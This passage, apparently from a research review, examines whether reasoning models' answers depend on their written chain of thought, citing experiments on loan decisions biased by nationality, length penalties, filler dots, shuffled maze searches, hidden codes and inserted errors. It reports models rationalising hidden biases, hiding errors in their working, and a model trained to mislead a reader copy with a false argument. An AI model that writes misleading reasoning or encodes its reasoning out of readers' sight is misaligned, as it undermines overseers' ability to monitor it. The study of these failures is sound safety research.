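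Another test by Arditi and colleagues suggests that the model relies on its reasoning. They took 1,200 responses whose reasoning didn't mention nationality, switched the nationality in the application, kept the reasoning fixed and asked for the recommendation again. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, so the model usually followed the tone of its reasoning even though the application now called for the opposite answer.

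When Arditi let the model add to the fixed reasoning before answering, 75% of recommendations stayed the same. Sometimes the model added a sentence that reversed its assessment, such as saying that the applicant's income was high after all. When he deleted the second half of the reasoning and let the model continue, only about 37% stayed the same. The model seems to have kept drawing on nationality as it wrote.

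One commenter suggested that the model decides based on nationality at the start, writes a rationalisation, and then reads its decision back from that text, because this is easier than picking out one word in the prompt. Arditi agreed. In a footnote, Biddulph describes a similar possibility, in which a model puts some indicator of nationality in its reasoning and refers to it when answering, and regards this as essentially internal reasoning with extra steps.

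That reasonably describes where the decision gets made, but the answer still relies on the text. The loan model could often do without its reasoning, which fits the term "vestigial", but it usually followed the reasoning when it was present. The swaps have the same weakness as the forced answers, though, because training never included a favourable analysis of an American applicant followed by a request for a verdict.

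### Competition between explicit and implicit solutions

Biddulph's account also predicts how reliance on stated reasoning might change during training. The loan model could apply its rule explicitly, by writing that the applicant is Canadian and should therefore get the loan, or implicitly, in the single pass that produces its answer. At first, a response that states the rule is more likely to be right, so training reinforces stating it. But training also improves the implicit solution, and once that is equally accurate, stating the rule no longer earns more reward.

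Biddulph describes this as a race whose result depends on how often the untrained model already reasons correctly in writing, how quickly it extends this to other tasks, and how hard each part of a task is to learn in a single pass. When training converges, the model keeps whatever mixture of explicit and implicit solutions it has at that point. Biddulph suggests that this could explain why, in an Anthropic experiment, outcome training slightly increased how often a model disclosed that it had seen a leaked answer, and then the rate levelled off.

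In the earlier calculation, direct answers improve until q − b reaches zero, and training then favours neither following the reasoning nor ignoring it. The model might still rely on the reasoning because nothing trains it to stop, just as it still writes the reasoning out.

A model's reliance on its stated reasoning will fall steadily only if ignoring that reasoning is more accurate. The commenter on the loan experiment argued that it eventually would be, because a model that depends on its own rationalisation will sometimes write a misleading sentence or misread a hint, whereas the nationality in the prompt is always reliable. The commenter therefore expected longer training, or more noise in the reasoning, to teach the model to use only the prompt. Swapping reasoning between Canadian and American applicants during training would speed this up, because the model would lose reward whenever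 it relied on the text.

That pressure would be weak in the original experiment, because the model was already right 99.5% of the time and had little left to gain. Yu and colleagues found that reliance fell under ordinary outcome training on 19 of 40 tasks, but the loan experiment didn't track reliance over time.

### Length penalties

One commenter on Biddulph's post doubted that useless reasoning would survive if developers penalised long responses. The commenter expected little of it in models trained only on outcomes, under strong pressure to be brief, and tested on familiar kinds of problem. Some models, such as DeepSeek's R1, were trained without a length penalty and so learned to reason at excessive length.

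Biddulph agreed that a penalty would probably remove vestigial reasoning, but had advised against one in the post. A model under pressure to save tokens might learn to pack more information into fewer of them, in a form people can't read. Biddulph suggested that paraphrasing each sentence of the reasoning during training might prevent this. In the loan task, a penalty would probably lead the model to write no reasoning at all. Biddulph would rather keep the unused text, because it may indicate what the model used to consider.

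Luc Feron and a co-author tested length penalties in *Side effects of length penalty in RL* (2026). They trained two small reasoning models on mathematics problems with a version of GRPO and the reward

reward = accuracy × (1 − α × s(z))

Accuracy is 1 or 0, and z is the number of standard deviations a response's length is above or below the average for correct responses to the same question. The function s turns z into a number between 0 and 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 0.4, a correct response of average length gets a reward of 0.8, one a standard deviation longer gets about 0.71, and one a standard deviation shorter gets about 0.89. A wrong answer gets 0, whatever its length. Unlike with a plain outcome reward, responses in a group can still get different rewards when every answer is right.

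The reasoning became shorter, with no measured loss of accuracy on the 2025 AIME. Feron and the co-author saw no degenerate text. They also gave the models multiple-choice questions with hints. When a hint changed the answer, the models trained with the penalty were more likely to give the hint as a reason. These results are mildly reassuring about Biddulph's worry, although a well-hidden code would not look degenerate, and much stronger pressure might have a different effect.

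The penalty also removed useful text. When asked to count the spelling mistakes in a passage that contained one mistake, the original Qwen3-4B was right 94% of the time, usually by checking every word. The model trained with the penalty was right 84% of the time, and in half of its failures it had checked whole paragraphs at once. A length penalty can therefore push a model towards methods that take less text, as well as removing text the model doesn't use.

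### Tasks that need the reasoning

Pavel Izmailov, a New York University researcher who also works for Anthropic and was on its original reasoning-model team, doubts that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to produce faithful reasoning. "Maybe it will," he said in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), but he thought the chances were "not very high". The article also describes research by Weiyan Shi and colleagues, who found that between 30% and 60% of the reasoning steps in open reasoning models had minimal effect on the answers to mathematics questions.

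Even if Izmailov's doubt is justified, a model working on a hard task could still depend on some of its written steps to get the right answer, while omitting much of what influenced it and writing many other steps it never uses. The loan experiment can't settle whether outcome reward strengthens that dependence, because the task never required written reasoning. Arditi said so in the discussion of the results, and expected a 7-billion-parameter model to easily learn a simple link between "Canadian" and "approve". People who expect training to make answers follow the reasoning would also expect little pressure toward that here, since a direct answer can be just as accurate.

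A commenter asked Biddulph about problems too long for a single pass, such as a 20-line proof. Biddulph expected vestigial reasoning there too. The model might be able to do steps 1 to 5 in one pass, 6 to 10 in another and so on, but still write out all 20. Biddulph accepted that most of the tasks people use reasoning models for are probably too complex for one pass.

On such a proof, both views imply that the model has to use some of what it writes, but they differ on how much. If the model works in blocks of five steps, it needs the results on lines 5, 10 and 15 to continue, but it could ignore the lines between them. An error inserted on line 3 might then change nothing, while the same kind of error on line 5 would carry through to the answer. A stronger model might do ten steps in one pass and need only line 10.

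## The view that written tokens can help without their meaning supporting the answer

The first two accounts differ on how many of its written lines a model uses, but in both, the model uses a line for its meaning. If it needs line 10 of a proof, it needs the result on that line. In the token-computation account, written tokens could also help in other ways. Each token gives the model another position at which to compute, whatever the token means, and a token could carry information in a form no reader would recognise. A model could therefore need its written working to succeed and still give an answer that doesn't follow from it.

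Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for this position in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, arguing that stated reasoning alone doesn't explain how a model reached its answer. They consider an explanation faithful only if the steps matter to the answer, the answer depends on the steps, and the text mentions every critical cause. The first two conditions roughly match reliance, and the third matches disclosure. The 2025 version also required the reasoning to be correct, but the revision relaxes this because a faithful account of bad reasoning will include its errors.

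They expect failures because a transformer processes a question in many ways at once, while its text describes only one. A model asked for the square root of 144 might recall that 12 × 12 is 144, run a procedure and match the question to similar ones, all in parallel. Deleting "144 = 12 × 12" from the written reasoning may then leave the answer unchanged.

Barez and colleagues largely accept the objection that a model has no such spare routes on a hard task. They write that in such cases the reasoning is "naturally causally upstream of the final answer", and they recommend judging faithfulness task by task. But they also ask how much of the benefit comes from the reasoning steps and how much from extra computation on tokens whose meaning doesn't matter. They cite experiments with filler text and with corrupted reasoning.

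### Dots in place of reasoning

Filler experiments replace a model's reasoning with text that is the same for every question, such as a row of dots. In early experiments, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than when they answered directly.

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that a transformer can learn to use dots. In its main task, 3SUM, the model gets a list of short digit strings and must say whether any three add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three work because their first digits add up to 10 and so do their second digits.

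A written solution lists the sum of every pair (11, 74, 28, 83, 37, 90), and the model then checks whether any other string cancels one of those sums. With filler, dots replace the sums. In principle, the model can still add one pair at each dot's position in one layer and check for a matching third string in the next. The answer position can then check whether there was a match at any dot.

Pfau and colleagues trained a 34-million-parameter model from scratch on 10 million examples. On lists of 12 three-digit strings, it scored 100% with filler dots before the answer. A model trained to answer directly scored 66%, close to guessing, despite five times as many passes through the data. On a second task, counting matching pairs in a disguised list, the best runs scored 93.6% with filler, 95.1% with written steps and 78.7% with neither.

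The model learned to use the dots only with special training, in which half of the examples contained the written pair sums and the other half contained dots. When Pfau and colleagues trained on dots alone, accuracy on longer lists stayed at about 71%, no better than direct answers. When they used written solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones, as in most human reasoning, the model failed to learn to use the dots in eight of nine runs.

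### Filler text in current models

More recent models can benefit from filler without that training. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models on four-digit multiplication and on arithmetic problems with five to seven nested operations. It prevented written reasoning, showed each model ten worked examples with filler, and inserted the numbers from 1 to 100 before the answer. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) ran similar tests on open models. One task is a short chain of equations. For example, if ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79? The model has to find 102, 81 and 243 to reach the answer, 164.

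| Model | Task | Direct answer | With filler | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nested arithmetic | 45.8% | 57.0% | Baherwani and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Multiplication | 71.8% | 81.8% | Baherwani and colleagues |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Nested arithmetic | 34.5% | 32.7% | Baherwani and colleagues |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Multiplication | 70.6% | 77.9% | Baherwani and colleagues |
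| GLM-5 | Multiplication | 42.2% | 39.2% | Baherwani and colleagues |
| DeepSeek V3 | Chain of equations | 31.1% | 61.0% | Brauer and colleagues |
| Kimi K2 | Chain of equations | 18.4% | 36.4% | Brauer and colleagues |

Many models have this ability, but to different degrees. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 30 points on nested arithmetic, though that figure is less reliable because the experimenters could not insert the filler themselves. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12.4 points on multiple-choice questions from adding spaces, full stops and similar characters. Smaller models tended to benefit more.

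Some of the gain from filler may come just from shifting where the model's attention goes, rather than from extra computation on the question. Baherwani and colleagues altered one open model, Qwen3-235B, so that the filler positions could not draw on any earlier text and so could not compute anything about the problem. Filler still helped in one multiplication test.

In other cases the model does compute at the filler positions. Brauer and colleagues decoded intermediate values such as 81 from the model's internal states there. They then replaced the internal states at the dots in one problem with those from another problem that had a different intermediate value. This changed the model's answer 35% of the time, and in 6% of cases the model gave the answer to the problem the states came from. The dots were identical in both problems, so a reader could not have used them to predict which answer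 the model would give.

This is a clear case of reliance without support, because the model does worse without the dots even though they imply no answer. The reliance is also unusual, because the model needs some text there but it hardly matters which text. Brauer and colleagues got similar gains from dots, numbers and letters of the alphabet, although scrambled sequences helped less.

### The limits of filler

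Filler tokens such as dots allow more parallel computation but not more sequential steps, because a dot does not feed a result back in as input. A value such as 81 stays in the internal states, where later positions can read it only in higher layers, so the model can chain only a few steps before it runs out of layers. Pfau and colleagues point out that a transformer with polynomially many dots can still solve only problems in TC⁰, the same limit as without dots. Within that limit, dots probably let it solve problems that it could not solve by answering directly.

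Even on simple problems, a model can need far more tokens if it writes only dots than if it writes meaningful steps. To find whether a string contains an even number of 1s, a model can write a running tally about as long as the string. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves that, for an idealised type of transformer, the number of dots needed to solve the same problem grows faster than any polynomial in the string's length.

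DeepSeek V3 already solved 31% of the chained-equation problems in a single pass, so the chain is short enough to fit within its layers. The task is therefore not a counterexample, even though each step needs the one before. When Brauer and colleagues mapped where each value appeared, the pattern with filler tokens looked like that single pass spread over more positions, but with written reasoning each value appeared just before the model wrote it down.

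Baherwani and colleagues say filler helps much less than written reasoning does on the same problems. So filler cannot explain why models succeed on long serial tasks, where the case for needing accurate steps is strongest. But filler does help somewhat, so a drop in accuracy without the reasoning isn't enough to establish that the model was using what the reasoning said.

### Training on the wrong reasoning

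Dots are obviously blank, but text that looks like reasoning could also improve answers while having nothing to do with the problem, which would be more troubling. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) produced such text in *Beyond Semantics* by training models to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a record of a search and a correct path. The records came from A*, a standard algorithm that repeatedly explores the square with the lowest sum of distance travelled so far and estimated distance to the goal. Because every step of A* follows fixed rules, a program can check whether a model's written search is valid.

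Valmeekam and colleagues trained one model on correct search records and another on the same records shuffled between mazes, so that each correct path followed a search of a different maze. They trained a third on only the mazes and paths. Each model had about 380 million parameters and was trained from scratch on 500,000 examples. In an appendix, they repeated the comparison by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 examples. The table gives the share of correct paths on mazes like those in training and on an unfamiliar type with long corridors.

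| Training text | Small model, familiar | Small model, unfamiliar | Qwen3-8B, familiar | Qwen3-8B, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Correct searches | 79.9% | 54.0% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Shuffled searches | 83.3% | 52.6% | 98.0% | 76.6% |

For the small model, irrelevant searches helped as much as correct ones, even though none of the searches it wrote was valid. With a different style of training maze, the model trained on shuffled searches scored 89.1%, compared with 56.2% for the one trained on correct searches. The benefit depended on shuffling the records consistently. When Valmeekam and colleagues shuffled only some of them, accuracy first fell and then recovered as the shuffled share approached 100%.

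Even a model trained on correct searches wrote a search that followed all the rules and then gave a different path from the one the search had found in about 8% of its responses.

For the pretrained model, the content of the searches mattered on the unfamiliar mazes. Correct searches raised accuracy there by 21 points over training on paths alone, while shuffled searches added nothing. Valmeekam and colleagues still consider this model's results largely consistent with the others, because training on shuffled searches greatly improved on the untrained model's 1.3%. But training on paths alone improved on it slightly more. On another type of maze, with open caves, training on paths alone did best.

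*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) reports some contrary evidence from other pretrained models, which answered questions better after fine-tuning on incorrect intermediate steps than on correct ones. So the maze models' small size and lack of pretraining can't be the whole explanation.

These experiments also differ from outcome training because every shuffled example had a search of one maze followed by the right path through another, which directly taught the model not to follow its text. In terms of the earlier calculation, following the reasoning was almost never right, so a sensible learner would ignore it. Because the experiments compare models with different training, they show that learning to write searches helped the small model, but not that the finished model needed to write one before each answer.

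Valmeekam and colleagues then trained the small models further with GRPO, rewarding correct paths. The model trained on shuffled searches improved from 83.3% to 99.5%, but its searches remained invalid. This is expected if reward can only reinforce what a model already does, since this model had no valid searches to reinforce.

The two models that started with correct searches are a harder test of the claim. In one, valid searches became slightly more common among its correct answers. In the other, accuracy on familiar mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of those correct answers with valid searches fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Outcome reward moved this second model towards correct answers with invalid searches, even though it already produced valid searches that could have been reinforced.

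### Illegible reasoning and hidden codes

Models trained on outcomes sometimes produce unreadable reasoning even when no one has corrupted their training examples. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, a 2025 study of 14 models, found that DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning, then returned to coherent prose for the final response. Claude models' reasoning was notably more legible.

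Some of the illegibility may come from how a company runs the model. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeated the R1 experiment on science questions with the same code but a different hosting provider. The average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.30. No response scored above 5, whereas 29.4% had scored above 7 in the original experiment. Anyone measuring illegibility would be wise to try more than one provider.

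Strange text is also not necessarily useful. OpenAI's o3 once wrote "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". In a discussion of *the unintelligibility is ours*, Biddulph doubted that o3 had learned to write this way because it was more efficient than English, since an efficient code would be unlikely to repeat a word. He thought the model's language had drifted because nothing in training rewarded it for writing like a person. If so, the odd words are vestigial and the model may not rely on them.

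A hidden code would be more serious than either filler or drift. Unlike dots, coded tokens can differ from one question to the next, so they can feed intermediate results back into the model as written numbers do. The limits on filler therefore don't apply, and a code could in principle support long serial reasoning that no reader could follow.

If a model hides information in its choice of words, rewording its reasoning should destroy that information and lower accuracy. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by having another model reword the start of the reasoning and letting the original model continue from there. Accuracy stayed about the same on most tasks, which counts against the idea that the benefit came from a code in the exact wording. However, a model that ignored its reasoning would also pass this test, and some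 codes would survive rewording, such as one that depends on the order in which the text raises its points. The model tested also predates today's outcome-trained reasoning models.

### Whether ordinary language stays the easiest medium

The earlier calculation compared following the reasoning, which is right with probability q, with answering directly, which is right with probability b. The token-computation account adds a third option, using the tokens in some way unrelated to their meaning. If this third option is right with probability c, outcome reward favours following the reasoning only when q is larger than both b and c.

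For filler, c is usually not far above b. Claude Opus 4.5 got 46% of the nested arithmetic problems right when answering directly and 57% with filler. Suppose its written working were right 95% of the time. Following the working would then give accuracy 38 points higher than using filler. For a learned code, c could be as high as q, in which case outcome reward would be the same for the code and plain language.

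The model's starting point would then matter a great deal. A pretrained model has learned from a huge amount of human text in which conclusions follow from the steps before them, but it would have to invent a code from nothing. Plain language therefore starts with a large advantage, though developers can remove it. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) describes models trained to reason in special abstract tokens instead of words, to make reasoning more efficient.

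Baherwani and colleagues tried to bring out hidden computation with reinforcement learning and mostly failed. Rewarding Qwen3-235B for correct answers changed which filler it tended to write but did not produce a lasting benefit from filler. In another experiment, the model answered two school mathematics questions in a row, with a reward for the second answer and a penalty that grew with the second question's share of the reasoning. The model reduced that share by padding its reasoning on the first question, rather than by covertly working on the second question while writing about the first. Removing the padding did not make its second answer worse.

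They had more success when they trained the model to deceive directly. They rewarded it for a correct answer and subtracted the probability that an untrained copy, reading the same reasoning, would also get it right. The model learned to state the correct answer early, write "wait" or "however", and then argue for a wrong answer. The untrained copy followed the argument to the wrong answer, while the trained model used the cue word to return to the correct answer it had stated earlier.

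That reward scored the reasoning as well as the answer, so this case does not meet the claim's conditions. But the trained model relied on its text even though a reader of the same text would have reached a different answer. A model that needs its reasoning can therefore come to rely on the text without its answer following from the text's meaning. The claim also requires ordinary language to remain the easiest medium for carrying out the steps, and a reward for correct answers does nothing by itself to keep it that way.

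## Whether answers follow the reasoning more closely when the task needs it

If rewarding correct answers teaches models to follow their reasoning, answers should follow it most closely on tasks where the model does badly without reasoning. Several experiments compare tasks by how much they need reasoning, though this also depends on the model.

Some tasks need written reasoning far more than others. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on simple problems of increasing size, with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. On one group of problems, such as deciding whether most of the digits in a string are 1s, both models' accuracy quickly fell to the level of guessing as the input grew. With reasoning, GPT-5.2 solved these problems almost perfectly, and the number of tokens it wrote grew in proportion to the input. On other problems, such as finding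 the largest number in a list, models could be nearly perfect without writing any reasoning.

Theory doesn't fully explain the difference. TC⁰ circuits have a gate for majority votes, so a transformer could in principle answer that question directly, but these two models hadn't learned to. Where a task really is serial, though, He and colleagues show that no training method can compress its reasoning into a few tokens. Their limit also applies to models trained to internalise their reasoning, since those models still answer in one pass. Models should therefore keep needing written reasoning on serial tasks, though they may stop needing it on other tasks as they improve.

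### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning in 2023

Lanham, Chen and colleagues, who also ran the rewording test, made the best-known early comparison in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They tested a chat model with 175 billion parameters on eight multiple-choice tasks. The model's reasoning averaged four sentences.

In one test, researchers cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for the answer. In another, they replaced a sentence with an incorrect version and let the model continue. In one question, for example, 30% of a population own a TV and 24% of those owners have at least four. When the altered sentence gave the second figure as 20%, the model worked out a total of 6%. That wasn't among the options, so it chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%.

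The two right-hand columns below give roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over the places where the experimenters cut or altered the text.

| Task | Direct answer right | Right with reasoning | Changed by cuts | Changed by mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
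| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Challenge (science) | 88% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC Easy (science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

As predicted, the model relied most on its reasoning in algebra, where it needed it most. But across the eight tasks, Lanham and colleagues found little correlation between reliance on reasoning and the accuracy gained from it. On LogiQA, reasoning improved accuracy by only about one percentage point, yet the answers depended on it more than they did on any other task except algebra. On HellaSwag, reasoning lowered accuracy, yet the answers depended on it more than they did on four tasks where it helped.

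Reliance is much more closely related to the accuracy of direct answers. The table runs from the lowest direct accuracy to the highest, and the effect of cuts falls almost steadily along it. Part of this is arithmetic, because if a model is right 96% of the time both with and without reasoning, its two answers can differ on at most 8% of questions, whether or not it uses the text. The test with mistakes has no such limit, because a model that followed a mistake would change its answer, yet this test gives nearly the same order.

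This is a problem for the idea that models follow their reasoning where doing so helps. On LogiQA, q − b was about one point, so outcome reward would have had almost nothing to reinforce, but the model still followed its text fairly often. A simpler explanation is that a model relies on whatever text is in its context when it has no confident answer without it. Lanham and colleagues note that pretraining, which teaches a model to continue text plausibly, may by itself make it depend strongly on what it has written.

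They also compared models of different sizes on a simpler measure, which was how often letting the model reason first changed its answer. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion. Models smaller than 13 billion mostly changed their answers less often than the 13-billion model, apparently because they couldn't yet use written reasoning. On addition problems with 2 to 16 numbers, reasoning changed fewer answers in larger models and on easier sums.

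The models in these experiments had learned from human ratings but had not gone through the long training on checkable answers that produces today's reasoning models. Lanham and colleagues also asked for the final answer in a new turn, which may have encouraged the model to reconsider the question.

### What models now answer directly

Many tasks that needed reasoning in 2023 no longer do. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (June 2026) tests 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks, using prompts and output restrictions that stop the models from reasoning before they answer. It summarises each model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model gets right half the time. GPT-5.5's time horizon was about three minutes.

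*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports the results for a newer OpenAI model on 37 of the benchmarks in September 2026.

| Direct answers | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM1k) | 84% | 97% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 64% | 89% |
| Chains of look-ups | 63% | 100% |
| Visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 28% | 92% |
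| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Hash | 4% | 20% |
| KenKen (number puzzles) | 3% | 15% |

The experimenters used a new prompt for Astra that tells it to give the answer as its first token, so some of the improvement may come from better prompting. They estimated that its time horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes, in line with the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of 30 minutes for mathematics. Their estimate is rough because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, and without harder ones the fitted horizon was 2.5 hours. To get a more sensible figure, they added ten imaginary benchmarks of longer tasks and assumed that Astra would fail every question.

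Subramani tested the same model on questions that link several facts. In one set, every question is about the same capital city, whose airport is named after an inventor. The model has to count the letters in the inventor's surname and name the chemical element with that atomic number. Each row of the table adds one step to working out which city is meant.

| How the question identifies the capital | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
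|---|---|---|
| By name, as Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| As the furthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| As the furthest downstream on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| As the same, but with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani thinks a person who knew the facts could answer in under two minutes, so human working time is a poor guide to how many serial steps a model can do at once. When some of the facts were fairly obscure, Astra could do about four or five steps and Sol could do two or three. Neither model ever decoded a message in a letter cipher.

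Astra may have improved because of its architecture. It may be a looped transformer, which sends each token through the same layers more than once, though Raschka treats this as a rumour. Looping would let the model look up one fact, then use it to look up the next, without writing anything. But if the number of loops is fixed, the computation for each token still has a fixed depth, so looping would raise the limit on how many lookups the model can chain in a direct answer without removing that limit.

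Small models remain much weaker at answering directly. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) covers models that decide in one pass. On questions that another model could solve only by reasoning, open models with 27 billion parameters answered 62–70% correctly. Every model in the comparison scored 21 to 38 percentage points lower on these questions than on those that a single pass could solve. Building the one-pass model on a network already trained to reason hardly helped. One version with 4 billion parameters scored 87.2% overall with one kind of base and 87.4% with the other. So learning to reason in writing can raise q and leave b unchanged.

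The arithmetic in the earlier examples is now trivial for the strongest models. GPT-5.5 answered 98.5% of four-digit multiplications directly in the tests by Baherwani and colleagues. An experiment on how a small model uses its working in grade-school mathematics may therefore be weak evidence about a frontier model doing the same problems.

### Inserted errors on easy and hard tasks

Jia and Mu provide the most detailed recent comparison of tasks, mainly using Gemma-2-9B, an open chat model from Google. They took questions from GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (varied, difficult reasoning tasks), and kept the 7,691 that the model had answered correctly in at least three written steps. They then inserted an error a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through its written steps and made the model continue from there.

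In the mathematics problems they changed a number or an operator. In the others they inserted a false statement, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was right. This produced 21,238 continuations.

| Task | Accuracy before any change | Error propagation |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 40.9% |

Errors propagated more often on harder tasks, but the errors in the first row were of a different kind from those in the other two. The comparison between MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard is fairer. Each of the five kinds of false statement propagated more often on BIG-Bench Hard, the harder set, by 12 to 24 percentage points. The pattern also appears within MMLU, where every subject has the same four-option format. Errors propagated 7.5% of the time in high-school psychology, where the model was 93% accurate, and 52.2% of the time in college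 mathematics, where it was 36% accurate.

Jia and Mu tried both kinds of error on GSM8K and on multistep arithmetic problems from BIG-Bench Hard to separate the effect of the kind of error from that of the task.

| Error inserted | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number or operator | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| False statement | 6.5% | 18.6% |

The paper's two most prominent figures, 6.5% and 64.5%, differ in both the task and the kind of error. When the kind of error is held fixed, propagation on the hard arithmetic was about 16 times higher for changed numbers and about three times higher for false statements.

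The kind of error also mattered. On the hard arithmetic, a changed number misled the model far more often than a false remark about the answer, which suggests that the model was using its working to carry intermediate results. The size of the change made little difference. Errors propagated 68.1% of the time when a number was increased by one and 64.5% of the time when it was more than doubled. On logic and counting problems, changed numbers misled the model slightly less often than false statements did.

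This makes one of the headline results misleading. A regression attributes 98.8% of the explained variation to task difficulty and 0.8% to the kind of error. But the only errors in its most difficult category are changed numbers, so it attributes their whole 64.5% propagation rate to difficulty, even though false statements in the same problems propagated at 18.6%. When the regression pools all of BIG-Bench Hard, difficulty still accounts for 97.1% of the explained variation, partly because the kind of error had opposite effects on different tasks and these effects cancel out.

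Two people also read 500 of the continuations without seeing the automatic labels. They always agreed with each other on whether an error had propagated, and their verdicts matched the automatic label in 96.2% of cases. On BIG-Bench Hard, however, the automatic scoring had sometimes marked a correct answer as wrong. In a random sample, the readers' propagation rate for that benchmark was 24%, compared with 44% from the automatic labels. Their rate was 15% for MMLU and 0% for GSM8K. The three benchmarks still rank in the same order, but the differences are smaller, and the sample had only 60 continuations across all three. Scoring mistakes are less likely to explain the 64.5%, since those answers are whole numbers that a program can match, but the human check didn't cover that experiment.

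### Whether the pattern shows need

Jia and Mu conclude that reasoning goes from decorative to "load-bearing" as tasks get harder for the model. However, they measure difficulty by the model's accuracy with written reasoning, while how much the model needs that reasoning depends on how much worse it does without it. A model might be 86.5% accurate on GSM8K because it writes out its working.

They interpret the low propagation on GSM8K as evidence that the model takes internal shortcuts and doesn't consult the altered text. But the model could also have recomputed the altered step from the question, then continued writing the remaining steps and needed them to reach its answer.

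Global facts had the most error propagation of any MMLU subject, at 53.7%. These questions mostly test recall, and written steps can't supply a fact the model never learned. The model probably followed the false statements because it didn't know the answer. As with LogiQA in 2023, it seems to have been deferring to the reasoning out of uncertainty more than using it for a useful calculation.

A weak solver is also worse at recovering from errors. Suppose a model draws on a given step 80% of the time on both an easy and a hard task, unless it catches an error in that step. If it catches 95% of errors on the easy task and 30% on the hard one, an error will propagate to the answer 4% of the time on the easy task and 56% on the hard one. The model relies on its steps equally on both tasks and differs only in how often it spots mistakes. Results for Llama-3.1-8B fit either explanation. It was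 less accurate than Gemma on all three sets and had a higher error propagation rate on each, including 62.8% on MMLU.

Some wrong answers may have had little to do with the inserted error. Jia and Mu started only from correct responses, discarding about 14% of the GSM8K questions and 42% of those from BIG-Bench Hard. More of the remaining responses on the hard tasks were probably lucky, and any change to the text, even a harmless rewording, might have led to a wrong answer. But they found that continuations with wrong answers reused more of the inserted wording than continuations that bypassed it, so at least some of the errors did spread through the text. Rewording a step without changing its meaning would give a useful baseline.

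The study also compares tasks given to finished models, without training any model on those tasks. It is good evidence that inserted errors do more harm where a model is less capable, but weak evidence about how outcome reward affects the link between reasoning and answer.

### When following the reasoning costs accuracy

Training for accuracy can even reduce error propagation, because it rewards a model for checking its reasoning as well as for using it. Suppose one response in ten contains a reasoning mistake. A model that recovers from half of these mistakes will score five percentage points higher than one that always follows its text. Outcome reward therefore favours recovering from mistakes, and it still favours writing correct steps and using them in the other nine responses.

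Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, offer a similar explanation for the behaviour of GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. They had it add pairs of three-digit numbers, inserted errors into standardised working and let it continue. They read a sample of 60 continuations themselves. The model openly corrected the error in 73.3% of these and followed it to a wrong answer in only 3.3%. In another 13.3%, it carried the error through its working but then gave the correct answer without explaining why.

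In the remaining 10%, the model hid the error. When adding 252 and 175, for instance, it made a wrong 500 part of an unnecessary but valid calculation, 252 + 500 − 325, which gives the correct answer, 427. Kang and colleagues caution that even an open correction might be a rationalisation, if the model already had the answer and detected that its text was leading to a different one.

All of these recoveries earn the same outcome reward, but when a model ignores an error without mentioning it, the text may no longer support the answer. On GSM8K, a set of easy mathematics problems, Jia and Mu classed 94.5% of Gemma's continuations as this kind of silent bypass and 1.6% as correction. The human readers agreed with nearly all the labels on this dataset.

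A low rate of error propagation could therefore come from either a model that follows correct reasoning or one that ignores its reasoning. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to know how the model would have answered without the reasoning.

### Models trained to reason

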